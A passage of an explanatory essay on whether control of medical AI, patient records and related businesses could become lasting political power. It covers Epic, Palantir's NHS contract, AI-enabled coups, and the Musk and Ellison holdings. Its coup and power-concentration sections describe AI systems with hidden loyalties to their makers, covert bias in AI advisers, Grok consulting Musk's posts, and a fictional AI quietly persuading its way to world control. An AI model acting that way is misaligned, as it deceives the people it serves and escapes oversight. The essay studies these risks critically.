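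Whoever controls a treatment could withhold it, or supply allies first, to achieve political goals as well as make money. The closest precedent is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments did most of the hoarding. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, accounted for 51% of the vaccine doses reserved by November 2020. Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia in March 2021, and India, a major supplier to poorer countries, largely stopped exports that spring. The US government gave American vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. A modelling study in *Nature Medicine* estimated that sharing vaccines more equally could have prevented more than a million deaths.

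These governments mainly wanted to protect their own citizens, and most did not demand political favours in return for vaccines, though there were signs that some might. In 2021, Paraguay's foreign ministry said that intermediaries had offered Chinese vaccines if the country broke off relations with Taiwan. The ministry could not confirm that the intermediaries spoke for Beijing, and China denied making the offer.

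Control of COVID-19 vaccines depended on know-how as well as patents. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but other manufacturers still lacked its know-how. The South African company Afrigen made a laboratory version from public information in early 2022, more than a year after Moderna's vaccine went on sale. A government can also exert control over a factory in its country, whoever owns the design.

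A lead in AI would matter most in another pandemic. If trials took eight months and one company's AI was six months ahead of its rivals', that company and its home government might control the only good vaccine when people needed it most. Patients with arthritis or high blood pressure can usually take older treatments while they wait for a rival drug.

State investors may want access to treatments too. Isomorphic Labs (2026) lists Abu Dhabi's MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund among its shareholders. There is no public evidence that their shares give them earlier access to medicines, but a government that helped pay for a drug could ask for it in a crisis.

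### Rival drugs, patent expiry and price controls

Competition has often weakened drug monopolies well before patents expire. Zasocitinib works on the same target as Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which the FDA approved in 2022. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, Sotyktu will have been the only approved drug for that target for less than five years.

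Rivals can also push down prices. Gilead launched Sovaldi, a cure for hepatitis C, in December 2013 at $84,000 per course. AbbVie won approval for a competing treatment a year later, and Gilead's average discount in the United States rose from 22% to 46%.

A new drug also competes with old ones. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* notes that the two established drugs for the disease rentosertib targets are far from ideal, but they are losing patent protection and getting cheaper, which would make them hard to displace. If rentosertib succeeds, Insilico will have to persuade health services that it is worth the extra money. In time, other companies will be able to copy rentosertib too.

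Many governments limit drug prices directly. The United States long let companies set most prices, but Medicare, its health programme for older people, now negotiates prices for some drugs that have been on the market for years. The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026 and were 38–79% below list prices. Governments can also issue compulsory licences, which let others make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent.

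These limits work poorly when a drug has no rival and is difficult to manufacture. A price cap is little use to a country whose supplier refuses to sell, and a patent that expires in ten years does not help someone who is dying now. Even so, a company would need to control such drugs for many important diseases at once, or for a pandemic, before it could dictate policy to a large state. Small countries with little money and no drug factories are much more vulnerable.

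### Longer lives for a few

A treatment that greatly extended life would be the most valuable thing a first mover could withhold. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Homo Deus* (2016) that a rich elite might buy longer lives and better bodies while everyone else went without. New medicines usually spread to the rest of the population, but Harari thinks this happened in the twentieth century partly because states needed healthy workers and soldiers. If machines took over both jobs, rulers would have less reason to pay for everyone's health. Old age is also one of the most reliable limits on a dictator's rule, and a treatment that stopped aging would remove it.

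This remains speculative, because no treatment has been shown to extend human life substantially. But AI companies are working on related biology. OpenAI built a protein model, GPT-4b micro, with the longevity company Retro Biosciences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested $180 million in Retro. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* reports that the model helped redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells, and improved them by up to 50 times. OpenAI did not offer the model to the public. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* cautions that models that score better on computer tests may not be more useful in practice.

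The trial bottleneck is worst for treatments that slow ageing. A company could test whether a drug lowers some sign of ageing within a year or two, but proving that it adds decades to people's lives would take decades, by which time an ordinary patent would have expired. A small group could accept the risk and take an unproven treatment in secret. If it worked, other people would eventually notice that the group was not ageing, and governments and drug companies around the world would have a reason to find out why. Selling the treatment to billions of people would also earn far more than keeping it for a few, so an owner would restrict it only if they valued exclusivity more than the extra money.

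## Who gains power from health records and AI in clinics?

So far, the companies that run hospitals' computer systems have gained more power than the companies with the best AI models. They handle patient records that nobody can collect from the web, and hospitals find these suppliers hard to replace. In the United States, the record-system supplier Epic pools its customers' records and builds models from them. England's National Health Service (NHS) controls its own data and forbids its supplier Palantir to train AI on it, but ministers decided in November 2026 that they could not replace Palantir quickly.

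### Why patient records are scarce

A developer can copy billions of web pages, but hospitals keep records private, and laws such as HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, restrict what they may share. Records also contain details that web text mostly lacks, such as which drug a pneumonia patient received, her blood tests the next day and whether she was back in hospital within a year. Models can generate artificial records, but these can't show how real patients respond to a new drug.

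Few organisations hold full medical histories for millions of people. An insurer receives bills from every hospital a patient visits, but they contain little clinical detail. A record-system supplier handles that detail, but only for patients of the hospitals and clinics that use its system. A public health service can have clinical detail from all the hospitals its patients visit, for a whole population.

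### How Epic turns records into models

At the end of 2024, 42.3% of American acute-care hospitals, with 54.9% of the beds, used Epic's health record system, according to the research firm KLAS. Epic's nearest competitor, Oracle Health, had 22.9% of hospitals. Epic's customers can contribute records, stripped of names and other identifying details, to a shared database called Cosmos, which by 2025 covered about 300 million patients from 310 health systems.

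Waxler and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe how Epic and its research partners trained a family of models called CoMET on this database. Together with Epic's software, the models could form a data feedback loop:

1. Epic converts each record into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The training set had 115 billion events from 118 million patients.
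2. The model learns to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word.
3. For a new patient, the model generates many possible futures. If 30 out of 200 include a return to hospital within a month, it puts the risk at 15%.
4. Epic can show this risk in software the doctor already has open. The doctor acts on it, and the result enters the record and then Cosmos.

Across 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat models built for each task, and they improved with size and data. This makes the loop plausible, but the study did not measure how much worse a rival with a tenth of the patients would do. The loop can also distort the data used to train later models. If a warning helps a doctor prevent a heart attack, the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well, and the next model may learn that such patients are at low risk.

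Epic's position as hospitals' record-system supplier may matter more than its data. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* (2025) that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those hospitals got models from their record-system supplier. Hospitals can choose a model because it is convenient, even when it performs poorly. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of hospitals were using. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic later overhauled it.

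Changing record systems is also expensive. Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, spent about $1.2 billion moving to Epic in the 2010s. A start-up with a better model therefore usually has to work inside Epic's software, where Epic can compete with it. In August 2025, for example, Epic announced its own tool for writing up doctors' conversations with patients, a service that start-ups such as Abridge already sold to Epic's customers. Epic built the tool with Microsoft's technology, so Epic itself depends on a larger AI company for part of what it sells.

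Epic faces several lawsuits alleging that it abused this position. Particle Health, which gathers patient records for other companies, sued in 2024, alleging that Epic cut off some of Particle's customers to protect Epic's own software for insurers. Epic said that those customers had taken records under false pretences. In September 2025, a federal judge allowed the monopolisation claims to proceed. CureIS, another software company, alleges that Epic pressed hospitals to drop its products, and Texas filed its own competition suit in December 2025. Epic denies wrongdoing. These cases are hard to judge from outside because refusing access to records can both protect patients' privacy and block a competitor.

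### Could one supplier hold a health system to ransom?

The philosophers Sparrow and Hatherley argue in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2019) that hospitals may come to rely on a single AI supplier for each task. One system could read every chest X-ray in a country, which no doctor could do. Hospitals have a moral duty to use the best system available, and none wants to admit to offering second best. As more hospitals use the leading system, its supplier gets more data to improve it and extend its lead. A hospital could keep a second system as a backup, but it would have to pay to fit both into its software and working routines. If only one supplier remained, it could hold hospitals and patients to ransom over the price of the service or its future development.

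The moral duty in this argument also works against a monopoly. If hospitals must use the best system, they must switch as soon as a better one appears. The best system may also differ from place to place. Sparrow and Hatherley themselves warn that a single model for everyone can serve some ethnic groups badly, which gives a hospital whose patients differ from the general population a reason to choose another. There is plenty of competition so far, at least in reading medical images. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them for radiology.

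The argument that early suppliers gain power over hospitals is stronger for software that connects a hospital's other systems than for a single tool that reads X-rays, which a hospital can replace without retraining all its staff. It is also stronger for control over how software is developed than for control over its price. In 2021 Google decided to shut down Streams, an app that alerted doctors at London's Royal Free hospitals to kidney injury. The hospitals had helped to develop the app, but they could not make Google keep it running.

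### Skill loss as a switching cost

A hospital that relies on AI may lose the ability to manage without it. The best recent evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). The centres had introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

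Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so trainees who learn with AI from the start might be affected more.

The study was not a randomised trial, and its own results give reason for caution. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either the AI did not help much or something else changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill.

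If using AI does make doctors worse at detection without it, the supplier gains bargaining power after the sale. Suppose AI would raise detection from 28 to 34 patients in every 100. A hospital that refuses the AI misses out on 6 detections per 100 patients. But if the hospital buys it and its doctors' unaided rate falls to 22, the hospital would lose 12 detections per 100 by giving it up later. The supplier's threat to withdraw the AI is then twice as strong, without any improvement in the product.

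Skill loss makes a hospital dependent on AI in general more than on one company. Medtronic, Olympus and Fujifilm all sell systems that detect growths during colonoscopy, so a hospital that quarrels with one can buy from another. A supplier would gain real power from skill loss only where no adequate substitute exists, or where installing a replacement takes so long that patients suffer in the meantime.

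### What the NHS owns and what Palantir keeps

In November 2023, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, awarded a consortium led by Palantir a contract for the Federated Data Platform worth up to £330 million over seven years. The platform combines information from separate systems, such as those for waiting lists, free beds and operating theatre schedules. According to Tech Policy Press, it has also begun taking in several hundred databases on subjects from flu vaccination to contacts with mental health services.

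The contract addresses the feedback loop that benefits Epic. NHS England's *Contract explainer* states that Palantir may not sell NHS data, even if anonymised, or use it to develop new products, for example by training an AI model. The NHS owns whatever it commissions, including the standard format that makes data from different hospitals compatible. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the commercial product that the platform runs on.

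Palantir can still learn from its work for the NHS. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 that the supplier will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and what they need to ask of their data (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Martin Wrigley, an MP who had read the contract, said at the same hearing that this "know-how" belongs entirely to Palantir. That knowledge should help Palantir win the next contract, even if every patient record stays with the NHS.

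A health service also needs its own experts to use its legal rights. NHS England says that its staff build and maintain many of the platform's national products. But Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the MPs that the service had lost digital specialists to redundancy and relied too much on suppliers' skills. This loss of technical skills may tie the NHS to Palantir more firmly than any loss of clinical skills among doctors.

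Public ownership does not guarantee good oversight either. In June 2026 the minister for health innovation, Preet Kaur Gill, apologised because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, who watches over patient confidentiality, incorrect information about access to the platform. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that she described it as a documentation error that did not weaken the platform's safeguards.

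### Many hospitals have not used the platform

Gill told the MPs that the platform was live in 139 trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services. But 52 of them, or 37%, had not used any of its apps, according to a *London Review of Books* article cited in The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*.

The *Guardian* asked the trusts themselves and found something similar. UA.News' *29 NHS trusts have not launched or do not use Palantir system* reports the newspaper's finding that 29 trusts on NHS England's list of beneficiaries had either not launched the platform or did not use its apps. NHS England counted one trust as active because the infrastructure for transferring its data was in place. NHS England has since removed the claim that 137 trusts were benefiting, according to UA.News' *NHS England removes claim Palantir benefits 137 trusts*.

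Hospitals can refuse to use the platform, at least for now. A minister confirmed in January 2026 that the government had not formally mandated it, in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026), and University Hospitals of North Midlands says it has no plans to use it. Refusing may become harder, because hospital, community and mental health providers are expected under NHS planning guidance to be using the platform's core products by 2028–29.

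Organisations that already have a better system can refuse the platform most easily. Hennessy said Greater Manchester's own system can match anything the platform does for planning local care, and also includes records from family doctors and social care. Its parts come from different suppliers, so the region can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Hospitals that relied on spreadsheets have gained the most from Palantir's all-in-one product, and Hennessy agreed that they are also the most likely to be locked in.

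It is unclear how much a hospital loses by not using the platform. NHS England said trusts using it carried out 117,539 more operations in a year, but acknowledged it could not prove the platform was the cause. The campaign group Foxglove found that 13 of the 41 trusts using the scheduling tool did a combined 9,073 fewer operations after adopting it, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove*. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so Foxglove's finding doesn't prove that the tool did harm, either.

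NHS England credits Palantir's discharge tool with cutting delayed discharges by 15%, but the Health Foundation, a research charity, compared hospitals with and without the tool and found no noticeable improvement in those using it. If Palantir's platform does so little for patients, a hospital loses little by refusing it, and Palantir's power over hospitals comes mainly from the difficulty of removing software once staff depend on it.

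### Why ministers kept Palantir until 2029

Palantir's contract committed the NHS to only three years, until March 2027, partly to avoid lock-in. On 16 November 2026, the health minister James Frith told Parliament that Palantir would stay until March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will start choosing a replacement in the second half of 2027 and that the process should take 18 months. Frith said that the NHS must avoid "over-dependence" and promised a competition based on open standards, but he did not say whether Palantir may bid.

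A government review had concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That is probably true, but the government had left itself only four months and nobody had prepared an alternative, so its right to leave the contract was of little use. NHS England took more than 15 months to choose a supplier last time. At that pace, it would have had to start by December 2025 to have chosen a new one by March 2027, and that would have left no time for the handover.

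Foxglove disputes that leaving was impractical. According to the blogger europeanpowell, in *One end date is not an exit*, Foxglove says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If so, the government could have ended the contract in March 2027 and still had Palantir's help until March 2029, the same date as under the extension. Unlike the extension, this would have committed the NHS to leaving.

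The new timetable is tight too. If the competition starts in July 2027, it will end in about January 2029, two months before the contract does, but a December 2027 start will push the end to June 2029, after the contract expires. The existing terms allow two more one-year extensions, to March 2031, so ministers could soon face the same choice again. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* quotes the Good Law Project, a campaign group, urging the government to help hospitals start choosing other systems immediately.

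Palantir's advantage is that ministers feared the disruption of removing it more than the political damage of keeping it, despite opposition from MPs, doctors and unions. This does not amount to extorting a high price from the NHS, since the contract costs at most about £47 million a year on average, roughly 0.02% of NHS England's budget of around £200 billion.

Other public bodies have had mixed success in leaving Palantir. Britain's housing ministry replaced the company's system and says this saved millions, europeanpowell notes, while the electricity grid operator reportedly awarded Palantir a contract without competition because critical processes had come to depend on it. The ministry's system handled accommodation for Ukrainian refugees, a much narrower job than linking data across a national health service. Shadbolt thinks British companies could probably build the NHS a replacement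 for Palantir, but that several would have to work together, which takes time.

### Chatbots that reach patients directly

AI companies can also reach patients without going through a hospital. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The same month it introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets American users connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. Anthropic added a similar feature to Claude within days.

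Chatbot companies weaken the record suppliers' control when they get health records directly from patients. American patients have a legal right to copies of their records, so a chatbot company can collect them from one willing patient at a time without a contract with Epic or the hospital. OpenAI says it does not train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, but this is a company policy, and HIPAA generally does not cover records that patients give to a consumer app themselves. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT to hospitals, so it may end up advising both a patient and her doctor.

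A chatbot that people trust for advice about their symptoms could influence which drug they ask for, which clinic they choose and whether they see a doctor. Patients raise the subject themselves when they ask for medical advice, whereas a chatbot could covertly promote a political view only when politics came up. Nobody appears to have measured whether a developer could profitably steer patients in this way.

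However, people may not follow a chatbot's advice very closely. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or overlooked correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions.

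A patient who distrusts ChatGPT's advice can connect the same records to Claude in minutes, while a hospital might need years to change its record system. But the patient would find it harder to transfer everything they have told ChatGPT about their pain, sleep and moods, which no hospital has on file.

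## Could control of these systems become lasting political power?

No company or government has yet turned control of AI into political power that others cannot contest. A hospital may depend on a software supplier it can't easily leave, but its staff can still strike, its patients can vote and its managers can sue. The fear is that AI could weaken these means of resistance, because they work only while the powerful need other people. A few owners, including Elon Musk and the Ellison family, already have holdings in several of the fields where AI matters most. There is little evidence so far that any of them has used control in one field to get what they want in another.

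### Why rulers need people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes limit rulers' power by refusing to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, KGB special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize a government without their cooperation.

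AI could make a coup more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people who must cooperate. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only 12% of the time (0.9^20). If AI replaces all but three of them, the remaining three all obey 73% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real commanders watch what the others do.

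Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup more likely:

- AI systems could be loyal to one person. A president might have military systems that follow his orders even when the orders are illegal.
- AI systems could have hidden loyalties. They would seem to serve the public while secretly advancing the interests of a few people, such as executives at the company that built them.
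- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

An AI system's open loyalty to a leader is the easiest kind for outsiders to notice, because it would probably appear in military rules that a court or legislature can challenge. 80,000 Hours thinks hidden loyalties might survive even rigorous testing. There is no public case of an AI system in use with a hidden loyalty. Grok 4's practice of looking up Musk's posts before answering political questions was similar but cruder, and users soon noticed it.

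Armies have so far automated only part of their work. The US military's Maven system has cut the number of people involved in targeting, and so the number who might object, but humans still approve the targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that competition could remove this human check even if nobody plots to remove it. Commanders in an arms race will want faster and cheaper systems, and keeping humans in charge may start to look irresponsible. The paper also raises the question of whether AI that controls dangerous weapons could ever allow for human disobedience. In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov helped talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo, so countries have reason to want even their enemies' officers to be able to refuse.

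AI could also replace the officials who watch a population. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees for 16 million people, or one for every 176. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI makes existing authoritarian practices, such as mass surveillance, much cheaper and extends them to more people. Governments that already repress their citizens will therefore probably be the first to benefit.

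### Force, money and information

80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme power. A group could seize existing institutions, become so rich that it could ignore them, or leave other people unable to understand what was happening and organise against it.

A coup is the most direct route to political power, and it may not take a large force. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a group that captured one government would still face all the others. Even the largest economy produces no more than about a quarter of the world's output.

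The economic route could work without anyone breaking the law. Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to oil states, whose governments get their revenue from oil and depend less on their people. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is also a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Income from AI would probably do the most political damage in countries with already weak institutions.

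A company might also outgrow the rest of the world economy. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output. If one started at 1% and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would match the rest of the world combined after about 12 years and have 99% of all output after about 24. It would have to stop governments from taxing it or breaking it up, and stay ahead of its rivals throughout, but leads among AI models have lasted months. 80,000 Hours accepts that this route is speculative, as is its suggestion that the leader in AI could claim the resources of outer space before anyone else.

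The third route, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, is the least studied. Companies might keep their progress secret, or AI might change the world too fast for people without the best systems to follow. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, even if nobody intended it. A company could use AI to lobby each member of a legislature individually, offering money and help with re-election. The persuasion experiments suggest that covert bias changes ordinary users' views very little, but a minister who has an AI system assess a merger is asking for an argument and may act on it.

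Each route makes the others easier. A group that controls a government can enrich itself and censor its critics, and a rich group can buy political influence and newsrooms. Both can keep doing so for longer if the public is confused about what is happening.

### What could make the power permanent

People have seized power many times, but they have usually lost it. Stead and Hobbs list five ways AI could help someone in power keep it.

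| Mechanism | What limits the powerful today | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary leadership | Generals, officials and company boards can remove a leader | Loyal AI carries out the leader's orders directly |
| Human redundancy | People can withhold their work, money or military service | Nobody needs what they withhold |
| Entrenched superiority | Rival countries and companies challenge the leader | A lead in AI keeps growing, so rivals never catch up |
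| Values lock-in | Leaders die and societies change their minds | AI systems keep applying the same values |
| Technological dependency | People can switch to an alternative or do without | AI becomes essential and the alternatives disappear |

Only technological dependency clearly exists today, as in the NHS's reliance on Palantir. AI is also speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is early evidence for one ingredient of entrenched superiority, but no company has yet used such a speedup to pull away from all its rivals.

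Human redundancy matters most, because a population whose work and military service are still needed can usually break the other four. It is hard to say how close human redundancy is. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of AI automating every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mainly shows how unreliable such forecasts are. Several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years.

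If all five mechanisms worked together, a regime might outlive its founders. Strikes would have no effect, an army of machines would not change sides, and AI systems could continue a dictator's policies after his death. If the regime also ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign rival to bring it down.

### Palantir in defence and health

Whoever controls one field can gain power in another if they can use others' dependence on them in the first to overcome resistance in the second. For example, a supplier could threaten to withdraw a health service's software in order to keep an army contract. Owning businesses in both fields makes this possible, but does not show that anyone has done it.

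The British government buys Palantir's software for both its armed forces and its hospitals. According to the blogger europeanpowell, the Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million agreement with the company on 30 December 2025, without competition and worth more than three times the previous one. The blogger lists 34 Palantir contracts, extensions and trials in Britain's public sector, and cites an estimate by the news site The Nerve that public bodies have spent or agreed to spend £992 million since 2014.

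In June 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) also criticises reliance on Microsoft and Amazon, and describes the government as "worryingly comfortable" with it. The MPs thought other companies could supply the same kind of software (UK Parliament, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026) and urged ministers to leave the NHS contract in 2027, but ministers did not do so.

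Rowe's *MPs warn reliance on Palantir creates 'unacceptable point of weakness' in UK* reports that the committee insisted its view was not ideological. But CNA's *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* reports that the committee also complained of a "clear mismatch with UK values" and cited the politics of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel. The committee's argument about lock-in is better, because Britain would have the same problem of dependence whatever Thiel's politics were.

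Palantir's NHS contract and its Ministry of Defence agreement both run until March 2029. The company could in principle use one negotiation to improve its position in the other, and the government could do the same by threatening to end both. There is no public evidence that either has done so. If anything, Palantir's military work seems to have hurt its health business. According to The Week, officials warned the health secretary in 2025 that the company's reputation would discourage hospitals from using its software. The magazine links the controversy to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement.

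Palantir has sought influence in more familiar ways. It hired Peter Mandelson's lobbying firm before it won the NHS contract, and in September 2026 Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the governing Labour Party, joined as a senior vice president. Public bodies can still turn the company down. London's mayor blocked a £50 million police contract in May, and Palantir responded with legal action, while French intelligence agencies have replaced its software with a French product, The New Arab reports. Five English police forces ended a trial of Palantir's software.

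### Musk's satellites, chatbot and social network

Musk's company xAI bought the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Punto Informatico's *xAI diventa SpaceXAI* points out that a single company, now branded SpaceXAI, owns rockets, the Starlink satellites that armies use, the Grok chatbot and X, where Grok answers questions.

Money already moves between these fields. According to iProUP's *Adiós xAI* (2026), xAI was burning about $1 billion a month on its models, while Starlink brings in steady revenue. Musk can therefore use satellite income to keep a loss-making chatbot and social network running. The company also rents computing power to its competitors for a total of $2.32 billion a month, of which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion, Google $920 million and the start-up Reflection $150 million. Musk could hurt Anthropic by withdrawing this capacity, but he would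 lose Anthropic's monthly payment, which is more than xAI was burning each month.

The clearest attempt to use power across fields came in June 2025, when Musk and President Trump quarrelled in public over a tax and spending bill. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that a government review had found most of SpaceX's contracts too important to cancel. The bill became law the next month despite Musk's opposition, but the government's dependence on SpaceX seems to have protected the company from retaliation.

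A government can use a company's position in the same way. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it did not agree to a minerals deal. Musk said the report was false. If the report was true, the United States held the leverage more than SpaceX did.

Neither episode involved AI, and nobody has shown that Musk used X or Grok to win satellite contracts, or the reverse. He also faces opposition. Politicians criticised him after the military version of SpaceX's satellite service slowed down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A SpaceX-Tesla Megamerger Could Benefit Both Companies and Elon Musk's Personal Fortune* (2026). By July, regulators on three continents were looking into Grok's image generator, and investigators had raided X's offices in France. Investors expect SpaceX to merge with Tesla, Musk's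 car company, but a former Justice Department official quoted in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026) considers the legal risks real.

### Oracle, TikTok and the Ellisons' newsrooms

Larry Ellison co-founded and chairs the software company Oracle, the second-largest supplier of record systems to American hospitals. Oracle also belongs to the group that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. The American partners' duties include protecting user data and moderating content, according to Capdepon Sendra's *Los Ellison, los amigos de Trump detrás de TikTok, Paramount*.

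Larry Ellison's son David runs Skydance, the company formed when Paramount took over Warner Bros. Discovery. The Ellison family now controls CNN, CBS News and HBO, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paramount-Warner Bros. transaction closes* (2026). Larry Ellison supplied much of the money and a guarantee to the lenders, as NDTV's *Paramount Completes Warner Bros Takeover, 'Skydance' Is Post-Merger Name* reports, and the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi also invested. The Ellisons have therefore used a software fortune to buy control of newsrooms, which is the best-documented case of power in one field being used to gain power in another.

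It is less clear whether the Ellisons have traded influence over news for political favours. Larry Ellison gave about $45 million to a group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gulf News' *Hollywood reshaped*. The Trump administration approved the merger in June 2026 without asking for changes. Distractify's *What Are Larry Ellison's Politics?* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that Ellison and Trump had discussed firing CNN journalists whom the president dislikes. If accurate, this is the most worrying evidence here, but Distractify gives no details, and the family took control of CNN only in October.

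The twelve states that sued to block the merger won a promise of a five-member board to protect the independence of CNN and CBS News. The company's own board will ultimately appoint the members, so they may not restrain the owner much. DT Next's *Paramount Closes Deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, Creating Media Behemoth* reports that Mark Thompson, who runs CNN, told staff he was convinced Skydance would support independent news. He now works for Skydance, so he had little freedom to say otherwise.

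Stern (2026) suggests in *The Ellisons Could Make a Killing in Big Surveillance* that the Ellison family's news channels could stoke Americans' fears and its technology business could then sell surveillance to the government as the solution. Stern identifies a motive but published the argument before the family owned CNN. Researchers could test it by comparing how crime coverage changed at CNN and at its competitors after the takeover.

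In January 2026, TikTok users complained that the app was suppressing posts critical of Trump and blocking the word "Epstein" in private messages. TikTok blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre for its problems, and a bug for the blocked word. To find out who was right, someone would have to compare many users' feeds from those days.

Nobody has shown that Oracle's hospital business contributes to lasting political power. American privacy law restricts what the company can do with patient records, and a hospital that disliked CNN's coverage would still need its record system. For all three owners, medicine has contributed less to their political influence than news or defence has.

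### A story from 2017

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about a small team inside a technology company. The team secretly builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing better AI. Prometheus first earns money by doing small jobs online, then by making films and series. The team spends the profits on technology companies whose common owner nobody can identify. It also launches news channels, which win viewers' trust with accurate reporting and then gradually change their political views. The team's political allies win elections, and the team eventually controls a world government.

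Evidence now supports some of these steps. AI speeds up AI research, and the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. AI can also change people's minds in open conversation, but the covert, gradual persuasion that Tegmark's team relies on barely worked in an eight-week test.

The economics are the least accurate part of Tegmark's story. In it, income from AI funds the media business, but in reality Musk is funding his AI with satellite revenue, and the Ellisons bought their news channels with an older fortune and about $80 billion of debt. Secrecy is also harder than in the story, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, outside investors and thousands of employees, some of whom leave for competitors. There is no evidence for the story's last step, in which control of AI and media leads to control of governments.

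In a more recent fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the company hides much less. The US government, afraid of China, brings all American AI development under one council, and a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the AI systems that advise the other members. When the president wants to block a merger that would help Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and he gives up. This route is more plausible than Tegmark's because governments already buy AI from a few companies. It still requires that nobody checks Apex's advice with a competing system good enough to find the bias.

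### Why power might stay distributed

AI may give only a modest boost to AI research, in which case no developer will pull far ahead. 80,000 Hours suggests that cheaper ways to improve models could also increase the number of frontier companies. A legislator could then check advice from one company's model against another's. This protection would be weaker where all the companies want the same thing, such as lighter regulation.

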